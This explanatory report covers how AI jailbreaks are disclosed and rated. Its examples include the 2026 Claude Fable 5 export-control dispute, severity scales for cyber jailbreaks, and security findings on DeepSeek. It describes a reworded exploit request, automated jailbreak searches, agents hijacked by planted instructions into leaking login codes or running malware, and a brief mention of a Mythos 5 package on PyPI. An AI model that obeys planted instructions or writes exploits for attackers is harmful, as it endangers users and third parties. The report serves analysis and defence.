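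Anthropic has gone furthest in treating jailbreaks like ordinary security bugs. It expanded its bug bounty to cover ways around its models' safeguards, and says it actively seeks reports on model safety. Piao and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's view that bug bounties are a poor fit for model problems. Anthropic's approach is based on the assumption that safeguards will improve if enough people attack them, even if no single fix removes the weakness.

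It is hard to compare developers by the number of flaws they disclose, because one may count a jailbreak as a security bug, another as a safety problem and a third as expected behaviour. If a security team rejects a report, the researcher should look for a separate safety channel before publishing the jailbreak. Piao and colleagues found eight vendors, including OpenAI, that sent AI reports to a separate channel with no reward, so a researcher may have to choose between being paid and reporting the problem to the people best able to fix it.

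### The CVE programme and AI in 2026

In 2026, much of the CVE programme's public discussion of AI was about using it to find bugs in ordinary software. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for a forum on the subject on 30 July. According to notes from the CVE Program (2026), participants described receiving far more reports than before, with some getting at least ten times as many. AI tools had found real vulnerabilities but also produced duplicates, false alarms and reports that made harmless bugs sound dangerous.

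Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that Jerry Gamblin, an engineer at Cisco, expected 70,135 new CVEs in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025. It also reports that CISA wants AI companies to take a larger part in the CVE programme. That could bring developers closer to the people who write its rules, but an AI company can help report bugs in other software without agreeing that its own model's jailbreaks are vulnerabilities.

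The growing workload is a practical reason not to add every jailbreak to the CVE list, since people can reword a successful prompt in countless ways. Participants at the forum already had trouble deciding which reports described real vulnerabilities. Recording each general technique, as in the CERT/CC note, would be easier to manage than recording each prompt, though someone would still have to decide when two prompts use the same technique.

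## How is the severity of a jailbreak judged?

Developers and governments had no agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks in 2025, when CERT/CC described two as low severity. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about the severity of a method for bypassing Claude Fable 5's safeguards, and the model went offline for almost three weeks.

### The export controls on Claude Fable 5

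Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anyone could use Fable 5, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Someone known as Pliny the Liberator publicly claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with unusual characters and fictional stories, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. Separately, Anthropic said that every jailbreak reported by 30 June was minor, and that nobody had found a universal one, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

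The other claim, the one that alarmed the Trump administration, came from Amazon, CyberScoop reports. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that they had simply reworded a security-testing exercise as a request to fix code.

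On 12 June, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic officials told the administration that the technique was fairly simple, worked on other models and did not reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

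White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix "the safety issue" and Fable 5 would return to general release (Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*). On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company in a letter that their talks had made "significant progress" (*Fable's Return and Fallout*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

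Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

### What nobody outside can check

Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models and says that many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All eight models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

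If weaker models could match the results in Amazon's report, those results gave an attacker nothing new. But the comparison covered only the vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers found. The same technique might have produced results on more difficult software that weaker models could not match. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models, but an outsider would need the report and the test results to judge that claim.

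Amazon's report and the assessment behind the government's order both appear to be unpublished. Moussouris read Amazon's report because Anthropic shared it with her. CAISI, the testing centre in the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards, but its opinion that they are "extraordinarily strong" comes from Anthropic's announcement. Resilient Cyber states that CAISI verified the 99% figure, a stronger claim than the announcement makes.

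### A jailbreak into the safety margin

The dispute was partly about what Fable 5's safeguards are for. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique only bypassed the safeguards for requests within this margin.

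Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers should block all "prohibited" requests, such as writing malware. For now, they should also block "high-risk dual use" requests, such as writing exploits, which both professional security testers and criminals need. They block many "low-risk dual use" requests as part of the safety margin. "Benign" requests, such as fixing known bugs or analysing existing malware, should normally get through.

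Finding vulnerabilities can be low-risk or high-risk. Anthropic thinks it is better to let Fable 5 find a vulnerability that other widely available models can also find, so that defenders can fix it, but wants the request blocked if no other model could find it. An analyst therefore cannot judge how severe a jailbreak is without knowing what other models can do.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

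Resilient Cyber describes a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that no finite set of safeguards can stop every hostile prompt, so developers have to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. Anthropic argues that a common severity scale would help them decide and would also give governments a standard for when to act.

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor first scores the jailbreak on four axes.

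| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many attempts | One or two prompts are enough |
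| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is public |

If the assessor scores capability gain (also called uplift) at zero, the scoring ends and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total to a level.

The assessor may raise this first level but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, if the model has revealed a serious, previously unknown vulnerability in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

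*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples for both ends of the scale. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and a jailbreak that produces an SQL injection example found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

Tenable's jailbreak of DeepSeek's R1 would probably also be CJS-0 or close to it, because keyloggers were already easy to get and professionals had to repair the one R1 wrote. The scale gives a lower score for capability gain when the attacker must supply expert judgement, and its highest scores are for output that helps experts. This could understate the danger of a jailbreak that helps only beginners, because there are many more beginners than experts. Mitchell reports that a large reduction in the expertise, time or money needed for an attack can also count, but an assessor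 must still decide how much weight to give it.

A CJS-0 rating does not mean that a model should answer the request. For example, Fable 5's classifiers should block a request for a keylogger even though keyloggers are widely available.

### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell is a vulnerability in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to keep records of their activity. The vulnerability let an attacker run code on a server by getting the server to record specially written text. It became public in December 2021, and many companies had to search their systems urgently for copies of Log4j.

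Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model so that it finds Log4Shell. In December 2021, assuming that no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have given an attacker a large and very valuable capability gain. Today every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak provides no capability gain and is rated CJS-0, even though the model's behaviour is essentially the same.

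A rating can also rise over time. A jailbreak that one researcher keeps secret scores zero for discoverability, but it gets the maximum score if someone posts it online. An old CJS level may therefore be too high or too low, so a record of a jailbreak should include the date of the rating and the tools the assessor compared the jailbreak with.

### Software vulnerabilities and malware

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. Its base score depends on how an attacker can reach the flaw, how difficult the attack is, whether it needs an account or another person's help, and how badly it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. Log4Shell has the maximum base score of 10. Scanners do not change this score, because an unpatched server is as easy to take over as it was in 2021.

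Malware has no comparable standard score. Analysts generally consider what the payload does, how the program spreads and how many victims it has reached. The package that Mythos 5 published on PyPI reached only 15 systems, but if PyPI had not removed it, that number might have grown quickly without any change to the code.

| Rating | What it describes | What can change it later |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | A flaw in a product | Normally only a correction or new facts about the flaw |
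| CJS level | A technique for getting past a model's safeguards | Better tools elsewhere, or publication of the technique |
| Malware assessment | A harmful program and its effects | New victims, or new ways of spreading |

No formula can convert one of these ratings into another. Log4Shell has a CVSS score of 10, but a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have a different CJS level in 2021 than today. Today that jailbreak would be CJS-0, the same level as one that gets a model to copy a tutorial exercise, which has no CVSS score because it isn't a flaw in any product.

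Severity ratings for malware have the same problem. A program that exploits Log4Shell may have thousands of victims, or none if a researcher keeps it in a laboratory. A keylogger can spread through email without exploiting any software flaw, so it may do great damage without having a CVSS score. A manager who sees "critical" in three reports should not assume the dangers are equal.

People might misuse a jailbreak scale in the way they have misused CVSS. Resilient Cyber points out that many organisations used CVSS base scores alone to decide which flaws to repair first, although the scores do not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected computer. CISA has since replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines with a decision method that considers such facts. Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that someone will exploit a vulnerability within 30 days.

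A CJS level also leaves out where a company uses the model. In Resilient Cyber's comparison, the same jailbreak could be harmless in a customer-service chatbot but disastrous in an agent that can change a company's live systems. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft likewise recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, instead of by the technique alone.

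*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about tests of models' hacking skills. A risk assessment normally identifies a hazard, estimates how often it will occur and works out the consequences. A test of what a model can do covers the first step and part of the second. The CJS scale covers more of the second step because it includes ease of weaponisation and discoverability, which affect how often attackers will use a jailbreak. However, it does not estimate how many people will try or what they will attack.

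### A developer judging its own product

If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, Amazon's technique provided no capability gain and would be rated CJS-0. This rule is almost the same as the argument Anthropic's officials made to the government in June. There is a good reason for the rule, since blocking something attackers can easily get elsewhere protects few people. But Anthropic wrote the draft just after a dispute in which a low rating would have helped it.

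The ban on lowering a level stops a developer from reducing an inconvenient rating afterwards, but the developer can still choose low scores on the axes at the start. A zero for capability gain makes the other three scores irrelevant.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale but object to developers grading jailbreaks of their own products. They argue that developers like to advertise models that withstand attack, so they have a reason to understate severity. They want developers to publish their scoring rules and to let researchers appeal to an independent expert. If a company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like an outside organisation to receive and grade the reports.

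Resilient Cyber compares a severity scale owned by AI developers to one owned by software vendors. Its author would prefer the scale to be owned by a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. He is a founding member of OWASP's project to score AI vulnerabilities, so he has an interest in which body does the work. That project covers poisoned data and misbehaving agents as well as jailbreaks.

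Outside tests can check some of a developer's claims. In July 2026, FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of publicly known techniques on each of four models. FAR.AI counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as cybersecurity or chemical weapons. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports no universal jailbreaks of Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 249 of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 448 of xAI's Grok 4.5.

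These results support Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 is hard to jailbreak broadly. They do not settle the dispute with the government, because FAR.AI published them after Anthropic had added the new classifier, and Amazon's technique was narrow. FAR.AI also describes its attacks as basic, so a more skilled attacker might do better.

### Which tools belong in the baseline?

To score capability gain, an assessor needs a baseline, or a list of what attackers can already use. Anthropic's baseline includes scanners, published exploit tools and other widely available models. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, called the choice of baseline an open question in *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), a report on how developers set risk thresholds.

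It is hard to decide whether a jailbroken model's capabilities should count as "widely available". FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with more than $14,200 for Fable 5, where its search never succeeded. Many jailbreaks of Fable 5 will have a low capability gain if an assessor counts what a jailbroken Grok can do, and a higher one if the assessor counts only what Grok does without a jailbreak. Attackers can switch to whichever model is easiest to misuse, which favours counting the jailbroken version. But then one developer's weak safeguards would lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks of other developers' models.

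A severity scale that compares each model with the others does not measure the risk they share. If every model could give the same dangerous help, each jailbreak might score close to zero, and each developer could reasonably say that fixing its own model would achieve little. The help would still be dangerous, and fixing all the models together might achieve a lot.

The baseline can also change quickly. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a public-weights model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on writing exploits for the Chrome browser. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos in 56. After Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusal behaviour, the model refused only 6% of harmful requests. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but Tom's Hardware notes that CAISI had reached a similar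 conclusion about the model's abilities.

A jailbreak that unlocked this kind of exploit-writing in another model would therefore have given attackers a larger capability gain before GLM-5.3 appeared than it would now. Its rating should now be lower even though companies face more attackers with this ability, so a low CJS level is not evidence that the threat has receded.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a scale from 0 to 10 that has no such baseline, so its results are quite different. Up to 4 points depend on how many companies and models a jailbreak affects, and the rest depend on the range of subjects and on the output. A technique therefore scores higher if it works on many models, whereas its score on Anthropic's CJS scale can fall to zero if many other models give the same help. 0DIN's method is more useful for deciding how many developers to warn, and Anthropic's for judging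 how much an attacker gains.

### What the scale leaves out

The CJS scale covers only cyber misuse. A jailbreak that produces chemical weapon instructions, a defamatory article or encouragement to self-harm has no CJS level. Anthropic's cyber classifiers also exclude fraud that involves no malware, such as investment scams written by a model.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar scales for other catastrophic risks. They also note that Anthropic's reporting channels differ by subject. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, and may discuss it publicly after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Researchers reporting jailbreaks that involve chemical, biological or nuclear weapons must be accepted into a closed programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this difference is due more to the government's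 action over Fable 5 than to the size of the risk.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls the framework "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft, though it had no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the Forum's version. The Forum's framework also covers only cyber misuse and has a baseline that changes over time. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

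Assessors give a jailbreak separate scores from 0 to 3 for capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. A jailbreak scores 3 for scope if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. It scores 3 for ease of deployment if a beginner can use it to run an automated attack. A score of 0 for capability gain means that existing tools are just as good, but the Forum stresses that developers should still deal with such jailbreaks through their ordinary policies.

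Adding scores together can rank a jailbreak that gives an attacker little new capability above one that gives far more. Suppose that one jailbreak scores 1 for capability gain and 3 for everything else, a total of 10. Another scores 3 for capability gain and 2 for scope, but it is hard to use and to find, so it scores 1 for deployment and 0 for discovery, a total of 6. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum's framework uses capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, which should reduce this problem. In Anthropic's draft, the assessor would have to correct the ranking by raising the second jailbreak's level.

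The Forum is more neutral than a single developer, but its members make the models that the scale will assess. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's argument for an independent grader therefore applies to the new framework too.

### Does a national-security response make a model malicious?

Techzine wrote that the government had in effect treated the model as a cyber-weapon. Early users of Mythos had described it that way, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Export controls do not imply that officials considered Fable 5 itself malicious. Governments also use them for ordinary goods with military uses, such as precision machine tools, because they worry about what certain buyers might do with the goods.

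Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the same difficulty with language models, whose ability to find a vulnerability helps attackers exploit it and defenders repair it. A government can reasonably restrict a very capable model on those grounds even if the model works exactly as its developer intended. The public does not have enough information to judge whether the evidence against Fable 5 justified such a restriction.

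The order's terms are consistent with a concern about misuse. It restricted foreign nationals but left Americans legally free to use both models, which would have been a strange response to software that attacked its own users. (Critics' accusation of "secret sabotage" that month was about Fable 5's treatment of its users, not Amazon's report.) Sacks also said the administration wanted Fable 5 back on general release once Anthropic had fixed the problem. The fix was an additional classifier that made the model harder to misuse. Officials probably would not have accepted that fix if they had thought the model was malware.

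Future government decisions may be no easier to check. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for measuring what the most advanced models can do. Secrecy may be necessary when a test reveals how to attack real systems. But if officials restrict a model because of a classified result, outside analysts will not know whether the result concerned the model's abilities, the strength of its safeguards or a particular jailbreak. They should not call the model malicious on the basis of the restriction alone.

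## Did analysts find a weak model, weak software or malware in DeepSeek?

In late January and early February 2025, researchers reported several security problems under the name DeepSeek, and governments began to ban it. The name covers a company, a family of models with public weights, a hosted chat service and a phone app. Criminals also used it for two unrelated software packages. The company's best-known model, R1, was very easy to jailbreak, the chat service and app had ordinary security flaws, and only the criminals' packages were plainly malware.

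### The jailbreak tests

In January 2025, Singer, Karbasi and colleagues at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania randomly selected 50 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. An algorithm found a way to make R1 answer all 50, and the test cost less than $50.

The researchers used 50 harmful requests, and the algorithm produced the jailbreaks, although Fortune (2025) described the requests as "50 common 'jailbreak' prompts". R1 therefore failed against an automated search, which is a harder test than a fixed list of known jailbreaks.

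R1 did only slightly worse than Llama 3.1, from the US company Meta. Futurism reports that the same method worked on Llama for 48 of the 50 requests (96%), two fewer than on R1. According to SecurityWeek, it worked on OpenAI's o1 for 13 requests (26%) and on the other models, including Llama, for 36% to 96%. A sample of 50 also cannot establish a rate of exactly 100%, since a method that works 94% of the time would still succeed on all 50 requests in about 5% of such tests.

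The people at risk are those whom a user might attack with R1's answers. The test does not show how much those answers would help an attacker, because it counted any affirmative answer as a success. Tenable's researchers had to repair the keylogger that R1 wrote for them. The test also does not explain why R1 is weak. Singer and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", but they did not test this. They also recommend that companies buy separate filters, which Cisco sells.

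A later DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, had much the same weakness. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a report from FAR.AI, found that V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request. Under three kinds of attack, it complied 98% to 100% of the time. One successful jailbreak had been public since the previous model and worked unchanged. The researchers tested V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own programming interface, so any filters there did not stop the attacks.

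### The US government's evaluation

In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three, answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models.

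CAISI also tested agents by giving them ordinary tasks and planting hostile instructions in the material they read. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as those built on the leading US models. In the simulation, some sent phishing emails, gave away login details, or downloaded and ran malware. The attacker supplied the malware and used the agent to get it onto the system, and the likely victim of such an attack is a DeepSeek customer.

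*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for US models. These rates show how often the attack works, which a ratio of 12 does not. Most of these attacks on R1 failed, but few companies would accept an assistant that a stranger could hijack in more than a third of attempts.

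Ticong also writes that CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using the vendors' services. That can apply only to DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4 are not public. In a 2026 evaluation of another Chinese model, CAISI tested US models with the filters that ordinary customers get, and Chinese weights with no added filters. If it did the same in 2025, the gap between 94% and 8% reflects filters as well as training. The comparison would still be useful to a company that planned to run R1 without adding its own filters, but less useful for judging DeepSeek's website.

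CAISI belongs to a government that presents DeepSeek as a rival. In his AI Action Plan, President Trump told it to evaluate Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the result as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". These are reasons to check the findings, though other testers agree with them on jailbreaks. A Chinese state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, has also found risks. In July 2025 it rated nine of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu as medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

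In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford criticizes CAISI's evaluation and says its report contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data in DeepSeek's models. Hartford develops open models and has an interest in their reputation. His point is consistent with the findings NIST announced, which concern performance, cost, jailbreaks, hijacking, political bias and adoption. But none of the tests behind those findings checked for backdoors, so the evaluation is weak evidence that there are none.

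### Newer Chinese models

Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes one reaction that Chinese models in general are "easier to subvert". CAISI had tested three models from one company, and its later results do not fit such a broad claim.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model with public weights from the company formerly called Zhipu. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks and none succeeded. Attacks that a program adapted to GLM-5.2 took longer to succeed than they did against other models with public weights, but not as long as against the closed US models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

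However, its safeguards had a large gap. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tasks that involved building working exploits with no stated criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the US models did. As with other models whose weights are public, anyone who runs GLM-5.2 themselves can bypass its safeguards.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, likewise did not refuse to develop exploits. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that had no defenders, after the testers had given it a starting point inside. This result concerns the model's ability as much as its safeguards, because a model that doesn't refuse is more dangerous if it can also carry out the attack.

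CAISI's page on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers the model's abilities and cost but not jailbreaks, hijacking or malware (CAISI, 2026). The lack of a security warning there is therefore not evidence that the model is secure.

### The open database

In January 2025, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz examined DeepSeek's public web addresses and within minutes found a database that required no password. It held over a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys. A stranger could have taken full control of it and perhaps gone further into DeepSeek's systems. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly secured the database.

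This was a vulnerability in the hosted service, and it put DeepSeek and people who had used the service at risk. Wiz listed what the database contained but did not run more intrusive queries, so its report does not show how many people's chats were exposed. The report also gives no evidence that a criminal found the database first.

Trend Micro's *What Is DeepSeek AI?* (2025) described the finding as a leak of data "belonging to over one million users". Wiz had counted lines in a log, and one person can produce many lines. The article describes the finding correctly a few sentences later.

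### The phone app and data sent to China

NowSecure (2025), a company that tests phone apps, ran DeepSeek's iPhone app on real phones and recorded what it did. The developers had switched off an Apple protection that stops apps from sending sensitive data unencrypted, and the app sent some device and registration data without encryption. It used an outdated form of encryption with the key written into the app. It also left a username and password in a file that someone holding the unlocked phone could recover.

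These flaws could harm anyone who used the app, especially on a network that an attacker controlled. NowSecure warns in its summary that they could expose prompts and confidential plans, but its examples of unencrypted data are less sensitive, such as the phone's language and operating system. Its list of addresses that the app contacted includes an encrypted one for chats. NowSecure argues that many small details together can identify a person.

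The University of Waterloo's *DeepSeek app security and privacy weaknesses* (2025) states that the university's IT department confirmed that protection for data in transit was missing. NowSecure had not analysed the Android app. Its co-founder, Andrew Hoog, said DeepSeek was failing to follow basic security practices "either intentionally or unintentionally", according to AppleInsider's *DeepSeek's iOS app sends unencrypted data to Chinese servers*. The findings therefore establish that there were vulnerabilities, but not whether they were intentional.

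There is good evidence that the app sends data to China. DeepSeek states in its privacy policy that users' data goes there, and NowSecure found that the app contacted some internet addresses in China. NowSecure also saw the app send device data to Volcengine, a cloud service owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The Volcengine address was on a US network, but NowSecure points out that a company can forward data from there. This evidence doesn't show that the Chinese government has read anyone's chats.

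This does not clearly make the app spyware under NIST's definition, which involves secret installation. People chose to install DeepSeek's app, and its policy disclosed where their data would go. Few users read such policies, so the disclosure is weak evidence of consent, but NowSecure notes that many apps collect similar data. NowSecure also suggested running the model on one's own machine or using a version hosted by a company such as Microsoft, so it probably did not think the weights were sending data to China.

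### The impostor packages

On 29 January 2025, someone uploaded packages called "deepseeek" and "deepseekai" to PyPI, the public site for Python software. The Russian security company Positive Technologies found them and, in *Malicious packages deepseeek and deepseekai published in Python Package Index*, traced both to an account that had been inactive since its creation in June 2023. The packages appeared to help programmers connect their software to DeepSeek, but they collected information about the user and the computer and stole environment variables, settings where programmers often keep passwords and access keys.

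The theft began only after a user installed a package and ran a command it had added, according to Positive Technologies' *DeepSeek popularity exploited in latest PyPI attack*. SecurityWeek's *Developers Targeted With Malware Disguised as DeepSeek Package* reports that PyPI removed both packages within an hour, but people or programs had already downloaded them more than 200 times. The number of people who ran the command is unknown.

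These packages fully meet the usual definition of malware because their author deliberately built in the theft, which took place on the victim's computer without the victim's consent. DeepSeek did not make them, and the attack did not involve its model or servers. An analyst should record the case under the packages' names, because an entry labeled only "DeepSeek malware" would lead readers to blame DeepSeek.

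### Inferring malice from weakness

Official accounts often combine these findings. OECD's *DeepSeek AI App Exposes Unencrypted User Data, Vulnerable to Jailbreaks* (2025) covers both the app and the model and classes them together as an incident, on the grounds that the app was already handling data insecurely. That reason does not apply to the jailbreaks, which researchers carried out in tests.

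*DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, says that the app "siphons data" to China, creates vulnerabilities for its users and relies on a model that "covertly censors and manipulates information". Each claim needs separate evidence, from the app's network traffic, its code and the model's answers respectively. The word "siphons" suggests secret theft, but DeepSeek's privacy policy states where the data goes.

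*Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further, saying that DeepSeek's model sacrifices protections "for the sake of the CCP's desire for speed and influence". Weak safeguards do not prove that motive. A company hurrying to catch up with its competitors has commercial reasons to neglect safety work, and Meta's Llama did almost as badly on Cisco's test, a result that can be explained without a government's wishes.

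Accounts differ even on the reason for the bans. NowSecure's technical report links them to use of the app, while its press release, NowSecure (2025), attributes them to "security concerns regarding the DeepSeek model". The difference affects what a ban can achieve. Removing the app from official phones keeps officials' data away from DeepSeek, and a government can justify that without proving malice, but it doesn't stop criminals from jailbreaking R1 on their own machines. A ban on the weights needs a different justification, such as the risk that outsiders will hijack agents built on them.

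### The case for caution

The best argument for avoiding DeepSeek is that a company under a foreign government's power may have to hand over data or change its product, whatever its managers want. This argument does not require evidence that the company has done anything malicious. Customers abroad might never find out about such an order, and would have little chance of challenging it. They also cannot rule out interference by testing the app, because the next update could behave differently.

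The ordinary data that the DeepSeek app collects along with a user's question can help a government identify targets for espionage. NowSecure imagines two people who ask the same question about nanoparticles. One appears to be a student. The other is using a new iPad on FirstNet, the network for US emergency services, and would be a much more interesting target.

The Chinese state also influences what the models say. Uren wrote in Lawfare of evidence that DeepSeek's models increasingly follow China's rule on "core socialist values". CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the US models did. Such training may have unplanned effects, which is one explanation for the insecure code that CrowdStrike found in tests mentioning politically sensitive subjects. Since no method can find every backdoor, a government that waits for proof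 of one may get it only after an attack. Avoiding DeepSeek has little downside if another model does the job as well.

This argument is strongest for the app and the hosted service, where the company receives the data and can change the software at any time. It is weaker for a copy of the weights on a machine with no internet connection, because nobody in China can read the prompts or alter that copy. Any harmful behaviour already in the weights would remain, however. The argument also applies to companies in other countries. In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 for all its customers, including those outside the US.

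A ministry can reasonably reject a supplier on these grounds, but it should describe the decision as a judgement about who has power over the supplier, not as a finding of malware.

### A triage procedure

An analyst who receives a report of "malicious DeepSeek" can sort it by taking the most urgent questions first:

1. **What exactly is it?** Record the name, publisher, version and source. One extra letter distinguished "deepseeek" from the real company's name.
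2. **Has unexpected code run?** If it may have, disconnect the machine immediately and treat the case as malware until the evidence shows otherwise.
3. **Has data got out?** Find out whether it went through a malicious program, an exposed server or an app doing what its policy describes.
4. **Who has to ask for the harm?** If the user has to coax the model, it is a jailbreak. If text from an outsider is enough, it is a prompt injection.
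5. **Does an ordinary task go wrong only with certain words or subjects?** If so, suspect the weights and compare results with and without them.
6. **Is there evidence of intent?** Record this separately, because the first response rarely depends on it.

The table applies the procedure to the DeepSeek findings.

| Finding | What was at fault | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks of R1 and V4-Pro | The model's safeguards | Filter requests and answers, restrict access and monitor use |
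| Hijacked agents | The model, together with the tools it could use | Remove unneeded tools and require a person's approval for risky actions |
| Open database | DeepSeek's hosted service | DeepSeek closes it; users replace any passwords they typed into chats |
| iPhone app flaws | The app | Remove the app, at least until DeepSeek fixes it |
| Impostor packages | Software written by criminals | Isolate the machine, remove the package and replace exposed credentials |

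A malware response should start with disconnecting the machine, which stops further theft and preserves evidence that a hasty clean-up might destroy. Removing the package does not recover stolen keys, so HEAL Security relays Positive Technologies' advice that anyone who used the packages should change their keys, access tokens and passwords. They should do this from a different computer, since malware that is still running could steal the new ones too. If the analyst cannot tell what else the program installed, wiping the machine is safest.

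None of this helps with a jailbreakable model, because there is no infection to remove and new passwords would not change the model's answers. A company that runs R1 in a customer-service chatbot can use one classifier to screen prompts and another to screen answers, limit how many requests each customer may send, and keep records so that staff notice repeated attempts. It should also deny the model access to tools and data that the chatbot does not need, which limits the damage when a filter fails. If R1 still gives too many harmful answers, the company can switch to another model.

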